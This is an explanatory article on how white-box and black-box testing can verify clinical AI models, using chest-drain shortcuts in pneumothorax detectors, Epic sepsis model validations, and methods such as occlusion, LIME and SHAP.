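# White-box and black-box testing of clinical AI: what each can verify about how a model works

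## What do white-box and black-box testing mean for clinical AI?

Clinical AI models take in patient data, such as an X-ray, laboratory results or a doctor's note, and return something a clinician can act on, such as a probability of disease, a risk score or a written answer. Developers, hospitals and regulators test these models in two broad ways. In black-box testing, the tester chooses inputs and examines the outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also uses the model's internal numbers, both those it learned in training and those it computes while producing an answer. Black-box testing is usually enough to measure how often a model is right. The choice matters more when the tester wants to know how the model arrives at its answers, because two models can give the same answers on every test case and compute them differently.

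### From an X-ray to a score

Many imaging models are convolutional neural networks, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 255. The network's first layer slides a much smaller grid of numbers, called a kernel and typically 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products.

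Suppose a kernel has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch of uniform grey, the sum is 0. Over a patch with brightness 20 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. This kernel gives large numbers at vertical edges, whether the edge belongs to a rib, a collapsed lung or a plastic tube. The network sets negative sums to zero and passes the resulting grid to the next layer, which applies kernels of its own. Other layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. Finally, the network multiplies the remaining numbers by a last set of learned values, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, which the product might display as an 88% probability of disease.

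The kernels and the final multipliers are the model's weights. There are often millions of them, and they stay the same for every patient. The numbers the network computes from an X-ray are its activations, and they differ for every image. A gradient measures how much the output changes when some other number changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by one unit raises the score by 0.001, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.001.

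Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, the network scores images that already carry a label, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores fall from the labels. An algorithm then adjusts each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss L:

w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this over many batches of images.

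### The chest drain

Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss on the training images, whether or not a radiologist would accept it as evidence. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. The examples in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) include pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in scans for COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

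The chest drain is the clearest of these examples. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. A model can therefore score well at identifying pneumothorax by detecting the drain, but it will then do worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

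Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on images from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured performance separately for pneumothoraces with and without them. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already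 being treated.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, which tested models on 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. Drains biased the models trained only on public data so strongly that, in some subgroups, the models could no longer tell collapsed lungs from healthy ones. Training on images in which annotators had outlined the pneumothorax reduced the problem. The final model still did better on images with a drain (0.892) than without (0.831), but both scores were higher than those of an earlier version trained with fewer outlined images (0.767 and 0.601). Drains remain a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training sets deliberately built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, to test whether its method could correct the resulting bias.

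### Where the two terms come from

Both terms come from software testing. Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*, already covered the design of black-box and white-box tests (Faught, 2002). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later adopted the terms for medical devices. Under its *General Principles of Software Validation*, testers design white-box tests from the source code and design documents, for instance to make sure that every branch of the program runs at least once, and black-box tests from the specification, which states what the software should do. The FDA expects manufacturers to use both, and warns that a test that finds no errors may have been superficial.

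This division works well for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote each rule and a tester can read it in the code. It works less well for neural networks, whose code is mostly generic multiplication and addition. The weights distinguish a pneumothorax detector from a cat detector, so running every line of code tests very little. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) gives the example of DeepXplore, a testing system for deep networks, where the tests executed 100% of the program's statements but activated only 34% of its neurons, the units that each produce one activation.

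That specification, numbered DEL7.2, is advisory and comes from a focus group that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, ran with the World Health Organization. Its definitions are close to the older ones. White-box testing examines a system's internal structure or implementation, while black-box testing compares outputs with expected outputs, without knowledge of how the software produces them. According to ITU, one practical advantage of black-box testing is that it requires no programming skill, so people other than programmers can write the tests and catch biases that programmers would miss.

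The focus group was designing a platform that would take trained models from developers and run them on undisclosed patient data. DEL7.2 assumes black-box testing for this platform because the algorithm may be a company's intellectual property, which the testers must not see, or because the model may have so many parameters that people can hardly interpret it even with full access to it.

### Secrecy and complexity

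Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model may be a black box because it is proprietary, because it is too complicated for any human to understand, or for both reasons. The two reasons often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use it, but its design is proprietary and secret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* therefore had to judge the second version by its results, across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, with large differences between institutions and many false alarms. Publishing the model would at least let hospitals see which variables it uses, and might help them find out why its performance varies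 so much.

How much publishing a model helps depends on how complicated the model is. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She gives evidence that COMPAS is secret but not complicated, and reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts equally well. If she is right, publishing COMPAS would mostly show how it works. She also notes that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very simple model, so a company that wants to keep its model secret has reason to make it complicated.

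The pneumothorax network is the opposite case. John Zech had made the trained model available, so secrecy was no obstacle to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. But the model was still hard to understand from its weights, none of which is labeled "drain". The fault came to light because a radiologist looked at the images the model got wrong.

Complexity is a weaker reason than secrecy for testing a model only from outside. A tester without access to the weights has to test that way, but one who has the weights and cannot interpret them can still measure activations, compute gradients, or switch off parts of the network and see how the score changes. DEL7.2 mentions counting active neurons as one way to judge a set of tests, which is a white-box measurement on an opaque model.

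### Levels of access

Testers can have several levels of access between a locked product and a full copy of the weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the most widely useful scheme for classifying these levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They also take a side in a dispute over how much outside testing can find, arguing that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

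| Access | What the tester gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs, sees outputs | Test sets; searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations | Searches that use this information as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Runs any internal analysis through the owner's systems, but cannot copy the weights | Gradients, study of activations, further training of the model |
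| White-box | Everything inside the model, including the weights themselves | All of the above, plus keeping a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, details of deployment, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods; better-aimed tests |

At the de facto level, a company can allow nearly every internal test without handing over the weights. The last row is independent of the others, since a regulator might have extensive documents but never run the model, and a researcher might download the weights but know nothing about the training data. In the chest drain example, the training data may be the most useful, because counting the drains in the pneumothorax images would reveal the danger before anyone tested the model.

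Definitions of white-box access vary. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) proposes seven levels, from checklists with no access to the model up to a "white-box" level that includes the training data. An auditor who reports "white-box access" on this scale has therefore seen the data, whereas Casper and colleagues use the term for access to the model alone.

Access to a model is also separate from the method used to test it. Someone with full white-box access can still run black-box tests, and often should. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had the whole model, but they found the drain problem by reviewing its outputs.

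The phrase "white-box model" can also cause confusion, because many writers use it for a model whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a bedside score that adds points for age, blood pressure and pulse. "Readable model" is a clearer name, since it describes the model's form, whereas "white-box test" describes what the tester uses. A readable model can be secret, as COMPAS may be, and white-box tests work on models that nobody can read. For example, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 small models, known as probes, to successive stages of an opaque network called MedCLIP. Each probe predicted pneumothorax from the activations at its stage. For X-rays showing a pneumothorax, the probes' confidence stayed low through the early stages and rose sharply from the thirteenth of 16 blocks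 onward, which fits earlier work on shortcuts that occupy a small area of the image. The team learned something about where in the network the prediction takes shape, but the probes did not make the network readable.

### Four claims a tester may want to verify

"The model works" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may provide little support for the others. The chest drain example distinguishes four of these meanings. Here, f(x) is the score the model gives to X-ray x, and h(x) is its activations for that X-ray.

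**The model performs well.** In the pneumothorax study, this meant an AUC of 0.87, which is the probability that f is higher for a diseased case than for a healthy one. Any such figure depends on which patients are tested. A model that detects drains would perform very well in a ward where nearly everyone with a pneumothorax already has a drain, but it could fail badly in an emergency department, where the pneumothoraces are new and not yet drained.

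**The model encodes a given fact.** A model encodes a fact, here the presence of a drain, if someone can recover it from h(x). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues came close to testing this. They used a clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax images by their activations in the network's last stage, without telling it which images had drains. In the cluster where the model made few errors, 84% of the images had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster where it made many. The activations evidently carried information correlated with drains. But later steps in a network can multiply such information by zero, so a model can encode the presence of a drain without it affecting the score.

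**The model relies on that fact** if changing only the drain in an X-ray changes the score, so that f(x with drain) differs from f(x without drain). The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 makes reliance likely but doesn't prove it, because it compares different patients. People with drains may have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to detect. Rueckel and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing pneumothoraces of similar size and including healthy lungs with drains. The more healthy controls had drains, the worse their models performed, as you would expect if the drain itself was raising scores.

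**The model behaves properly for every input in a set.** A tester might want a guarantee that adding a chest drain to an X-ray never moves the score by more than 0.05 (|f(x with drain) − f(x)| ≤ 0.05 for every x in a set S). Testing examples one by one cannot provide this unless S is small. The number of possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has more than 120,000 digits. Myers (2012), in the third edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, holds that exhaustive testing is in general impossible for both black-box and white-box tests, and Casper and colleagues make the same point about any finite number of queries to a black box. For larger sets, the guarantee requires a mathematical proof from the weights, which in turn requires an exact definition of S. S could be every X-ray within two brightness levels of a given one, but it could not be every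 X-ray with a chest drain, because nobody has defined a chest drain in terms of pixels.

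## How much can tests of inputs and outputs establish?

A black-box test on a sample of patients estimates how well the model performs on similar patients. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, ran such a test on hChestXR, a European-approved product that marks seven kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. They collected X-rays of 940 adults from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Every patient had also had a CT scan, which radiologists used to decide the correct answer.

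### What a test set measures

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. hChestXR flagged 19 of the 21 X-rays on which radiologists could see a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag. hChestXR's specificity was 98% (898 of 919).

A different group of 21 patients would have given a somewhat different sensitivity, so Basar and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 97%. If many teams repeated the study and calculated intervals the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for specificity is much narrower, 97% to 99%, because it is based on 919 patients.

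Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give the chance that a flagged patient has a pneumothorax, which also depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. The product flagged 40 X-rays and was wrong about 21 of them, mainly because only 2.2% of the patients had a visible pneumothorax. On a ward where 20% of patients had one, about 91% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

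For models that output probabilities, a test can also measure calibration, which is how well the probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20 should have it. Basar and colleagues could not check this because they had only yes-or-no outputs. They would have needed the probabilities behind those outputs, but not the model's weights.

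All of these estimates apply to patients like the ones in the sample. Of the 21 pneumothoraces, 17 came from one hospital in Izmir, and a doctor had ordered a CT scan for every patient. The 90% sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of what the sensitivity would be at a walk-in clinic in another country.

### When no test fails

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 300 test images, drawn independently and at random from the images it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

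(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model has no failures on 300 randomly sampled X-rays, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of such images. For n tests without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. In a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures a year.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but X-rays of the same patient are not. The public collection used in the chest drain study averages between three and four X-rays per patient, so a sample of its images can provide less evidence than the same number of images from different patients.

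The bound also applies only to the overall failure rate, which can be low even if the model always fails in some rare situation. Imagine that a model goes wrong whenever a particular marker appears in the corner of the image, and that 1 in 10,000 images has this marker. The chance that none of the 300 test images contains it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^300 ≈ 0.970

The test has about a 97% chance of never triggering the fault. A tester would need about 30,000 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one with the marker. Someone who already suspected the marker could add it to a few images and find the fault in minutes, but ruling out every possible marker would require a proof based on the model's weights.

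### Failures inside a good average

A failure can affect many patients and still be hard to see in the overall score when one label covers several different groups of patients and nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. They examined a model for hip fractures that had an almost perfect AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall. After a radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance, they found that the model's sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for subtle fractures, which are the ones a doctor would most want help detecting.

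Only 38 fractures were subtle, however, so the 95% interval for that 90.0% is roughly 76% to 96%. Dividing a test set into groups makes failures easier to see but leaves fewer patients in each group.

The harder problem is knowing which groups to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods. Labelling every group in advance works only for groups that someone has thought of. Reviewing the model's errors, which revealed the chest drain problem, depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern. Clustering images by the model's activations requires access to the model's internals. It worked for the chest drains but hardly helped with a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where the model had an AUC of 0.98 on images showing metal hardware and 0.76 on those showing degenerative joint disease.

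Hospitals and developers more often group patients by recorded attributes, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot reveal failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. According to the same paper, clustering by a network's activations has a related weakness. Training tends to make networks less sensitive to irrelevant variation, so the activations may have lost the differences that the tester hopes to group by.

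Recent models can miss every tested case of a diagnosis. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models that give text answers to questions about images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer, using X-rays from the same public collection as the chest drain study. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. By the 3/n rule, each model's true sensitivity on such images is probably below 0.7%.

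Kale and Bajwa then looked for other explanations of the result. They repeated the test on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, and both models again detected 0 of 432, missing even the 144 largest. Qwen never answered "yes" under any of four phrasings of the question, and a version about ten times larger found only 19 of the original 432. When asked about chest drains in 150 pneumothorax images, Qwen reported one in 53% of them, so it could often report the treatment while missing the disease. The written explanations did not reveal the errors either, as HuatuoGPT-Vision often described the lungs as well expanded in patients with a pneumothorax.

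The paper's title slightly overstates how misleading the average was for those two models. They answered 53% and 52% of all questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so their overall scores were already a reason not to use them. MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average. It had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but found only 38% of the pneumothoraces. It also found 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to inflate, but only by wrongly flagging 68% of the X-rays without it.

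The answers alone don't establish whether the two failing models miss a pneumothorax or detect it and still answer "no". Kale and Bajwa had to examine output probabilities and activations to investigate this.

### Different calculations, same answers

Even a test of every possible input would not settle how a model works inside. Suppose model A takes a number x and returns it unchanged, while model B computes

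max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0)

where max picks the larger of two numbers. For x = 3, model B computes 3 − 0 = 3. For x = −3, it computes 0 − 3 = −3. The result equals x for every x, so A and B always give the same output.

Model B is a very small neural network. It has two units that set negative numbers to zero, as the imaging networks in the previous section do, and a final step that subtracts one unit's output from the other's. Its activations are 3 and 0 for the first input and 0 and 3 for the second, while model A has no such units. Multiplying the numbers going into both units by any positive number, such as 10, and dividing the result by the same number gives unlimited further versions. All these models give the same answer to every input, so the differences between them don't affect a patient, but no black-box test can determine which calculation produced the answer.

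Patients are at risk when two models agree on all the test data but disagree elsewhere. For example, if every X-ray with a pneumothorax in a data set shows a chest drain and no other X-ray does, a model that detects drains perfectly will give the same results on that data set as one that detects pneumothorax perfectly.

| X-ray | Drain detector | Disease detector | In the data set? |
|---|---|---|---|
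| Pneumothorax, drain | Flags | Flags | Yes |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | Does not flag | Flags | No |
| No pneumothorax, drain | Flags | Does not flag | No |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | Does not flag | Does not flag | Yes |

Both models get every test image right, and a million more images of the same two kinds would not distinguish them. The tester needs X-rays of the kinds in the two middle rows, and must either find patients with such X-rays or edit existing images.

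*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* shows how much work this can take. The team balanced its test sets across all four combinations, but one of its two image collections had no labels for drains, so they had to train a separate model to detect drains and discard the images for which its predictions were uncertain. Each final test set had 100 images, 25 per combination. Even if a model made no mistakes on 25 images, the upper bound on its failure rate for that combination would be about 11%.

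Testers also have to know that chest drains are a problem before they can label them and check their influence. In Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues' *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), clinicians told an AI coding agent what they wanted, and the agent built and trained the model. For pneumothorax, the request drew on clinicians' knowledge of drains. The share of false alarms that came from X-rays with drains dropped from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains had no influence. Measuring this drop required only the model's outputs and drain labels.

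### Models that differ only by chance

Training usually starts with some or all of a model's weights set to random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds end up with different weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere.

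In the imaginary data set above, the disease and the drain fit the labels equally well, so which one the model learns can depend on details of the training procedure, including the seed. In the usual account of shortcuts, by contrast, training rewards the use of drains, and retraining with a new seed should produce much the same fault.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The AUCs differed more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set. The smaller sample from the new camera (287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set) would produce some extra variation, but the difference remained after the team allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two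 of the models had similar calibration on all the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Their kidney experiment used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained 15 models, using three network designs with five random seeds each, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. On ordinary test data, the models' scores on a measure of precision and recall ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. When the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and spread further apart. The effects were very different for two models that differed only in their seed, and most of the decisions that changed in one model were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

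Kidney function varies a little over the day, so even a good model might respond to the shifted times, but that does not explain why two models with the same design and training data would respond so differently. The evidence from a third experiment, on skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy varied between models within some skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

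They conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model and cannot be assumed to hold for others of the same design. A hospital that accepts an update therefore needs new tests, even if the developer reports the same accuracy as before. Underspecification can also be useful, because a less fragile model may be just as accurate. When the team trained a kidney model without the time stamps, it did just as well on the ordinary test.

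### Testing where the model will be used

External validation is the usual way to check whether a model's performance carries over to patients from places or periods that its developers did not use. Performance can fall substantially. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (Ishikawa, 2026) tested a published model that detects lung sliding, the normal movement of the lung's surface against the chest wall, which is absent in a pneumothorax. The model's AUC was 0.96 on data from the original site and 0.71 on a mixture of outside sources.

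The best-known case is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the team checked the scores against whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients, of whom only about 12% had sepsis, and missed 67% of all patients with sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

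The team could measure all this without the model's formula, but to explain it they needed to know how Epic had built the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians were already recognising. Singh said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

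Results differed at other hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from outside validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital system can train further on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the four-system study described in the previous section, compared both versions on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every site. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

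The newer version still needs testing at each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told the health technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that the company agrees models benefit from local validation and gives customers similar advice.

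The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. They compared the same patients' scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

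Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians throughout, which avoids a problem with testing models already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the research definition of sepsis. The patient may then be labeled as having sepsis partly because of the alert, which makes the alert look correct. The four-system study had this weakness because its sites were already acting on the new model's alerts, although their sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels.

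Black-box testing is best at measuring the whole system as a hospital runs it, including the incoming data, the alert threshold and the timing, even if nobody understands the model. The second version of Epic's model, for instance, gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. Nobody could have worked out those percentages from the model's weights, because they depend on when patients arrive and how quickly each hospital tests their blood. Finding out whether the alerts save lives would still require a trial.

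## Can outside tests show what a model bases its answers on?

Comparing patients with and without chest drains can suggest, but can't prove, that a model relies on the drain. A more direct test is to run the model on an X-ray, alter one thing in the image, such as the drain, and run the model again. If the model always gives the same score to the same input, the alteration must have caused any difference in the score. This test needs only the model's outputs, but the tester has to make sure that the edit changed nothing else.

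### Changes with a predictable effect

Software engineers call an experiment a metamorphic test when the tester changes an input and can say in advance how the output should respond. ITU's test specification mentions the technique for cases where representative test data would be impossible or too expensive to collect. It also suggests brightening an image as a cheap way to make a second input that should produce a similar output.

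Some changes to an input, such as brightening an X-ray slightly or rewording a medical question without altering its meaning, should not affect the model's output. Other changes should affect it in a predictable way, as when painting out the visible edge of a collapsed lung lowers the pneumothorax score. The tester writes each expectation as a rule, such as |f(brightened x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.05, where f(x) is the model's score for X-ray x, and counts the X-rays that break it.

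The rule compares the model's outputs with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the patient has a pneumothorax. A hospital could run the test on thousands of unlabelled images from its own scanners. But a useless model that scores every image 0.5 would pass every test in which the output should stay the same, so the tester also needs tests in which the output should change.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the second kind that Bedi and colleagues ran on language models in 2025. Bedi's team replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. The medicine in each question stayed the same, but every model's accuracy fell substantially. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The altered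 questions may also be harder, since the model must now rule out every other option.

### Covering part of an image

Occlusion is the simplest way to look for what a model relies on without suspecting a particular feature beforehand. The tester covers a small square of the image with grey, records the new score, moves the square along and repeats. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 takes 196 runs. If the score is 0.88 for the intact X-ray, falls to 0.35 when the square covers the drain, and hardly changes elsewhere, the model probably relies on something in that region. *MiMICRI*, a paper on explaining heart-imaging models, notes that methods like this work on any model, and that researchers have used them to look for brain features linked to autism.

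Covering part of an X-ray with a grey square adds something that was absent from the network's training images, so part of the resulting drop in its score may be a response to the square itself. Covering equally large patches in unimportant places gives a baseline for comparison.

Occlusion can also miss features that a model relies on. Suppose a model scores an X-ray by taking the larger of two numbers, one for evidence of a drain and one for evidence of a lung edge, and both are 0.9. Covering either feature alone leaves the score at 0.9. The model uses both, but the tester would see this only by covering them together. With 196 squares, there are 19,110 possible pairs to cover and many more groups of three.

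### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) try many combinations and summarise the results in a simpler form.

LIME builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For an X-ray, the software might divide the image into 50 regions, make 1,000 copies with different regions covered at random, and collect the model's score for each copy. It then fits

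g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

to those scores, where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is covered. Copies that keep more of the original image count more heavily in the fit. A large w for the region with the drain means that showing this region tended to raise the score. These multipliers belong to the surrogate and are unrelated to the network's weights, so they are only as good as the fit.

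SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n features of one case, and the payoff v(S) is the model's score when only the features in the set S are available. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds when the features arrive in random order.

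Take an imaginary pneumothorax model with two features, the drain and the lung edge.

| Features available | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Drain only | 0.60 |
| Lung edge only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

With two features there are two orderings, each with a weight of ½:

φ(drain) = ½ (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.55

φ(edge) = ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. The drain accounts for more than two thirds of that difference, which should concern a radiologist.

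The Shapley values don't show how the model combines the features. A second model that starts at 0.10 and always adds 0.55 for a drain and 0.25 for a lung edge has the same Shapley values, even though the drain adds more in the first model when the edge is visible. The four scores in the table would show this difference. But a case with 30 features has more than a billion combinations, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses the model's structure to calculate them.

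Someone must also decide how to represent information that is "not available". Most models need a number in every field, so the software commonly fills the gap with values from other patients, which can produce combinations that no real patient could have. For example, laboratories calculate the kidneys' filtration rate from the level of creatinine in the blood, so the two values no longer match if the software replaces only one. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says that altered patient records should stay physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations of this sort. Different ways of filling the gaps can give different Shapley values for the same model and patient.

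LIME and the general form of SHAP need only a model's outputs, while some faster versions of SHAP use its internal structure. Afolabi and colleagues consider both methods limited because they highlight influential features without revealing the associations the model has learned.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the hospital

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they based their answers on. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative training images came from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and the negative ones came from the public collection used in the chest drain study. Any consistent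 difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label.

The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the first models' sources. The team checked whether the gap came from the models' complexity or from positive X-rays that showed no signs of COVID-19. Simpler models did no better on outside images, and the gap remained when only X-rays with visible signs of the disease counted as positive.

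To find candidate shortcuts, the team used gradient-based heat maps, which highlighted the image borders, the shoulders and the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. To test the markers, they swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a score p. The log odds for the negative X-ray rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The log odds for the positive one fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

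As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. On the positive X-ray, no random swap lowered the score as much as swapping the marker did. On the negative one, four of the 1,000 raised it more than the marker did. In a separate test, moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four random patches raised them more. These results are for individual X-rays and don't give the typical size of the effect. The controls make it hard to attribute the changes to the editing itself, which a plain occlusion test can't rule out.

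The swaps required only a precise score for each image. If a product answered only "yes" or "no", a swap would have shown an effect only when it moved the score across the product's threshold. The heat maps required gradients, but an outsider might have thought to test the markers without them, because an earlier study had found that pneumonia detectors can learn from text on X-rays.

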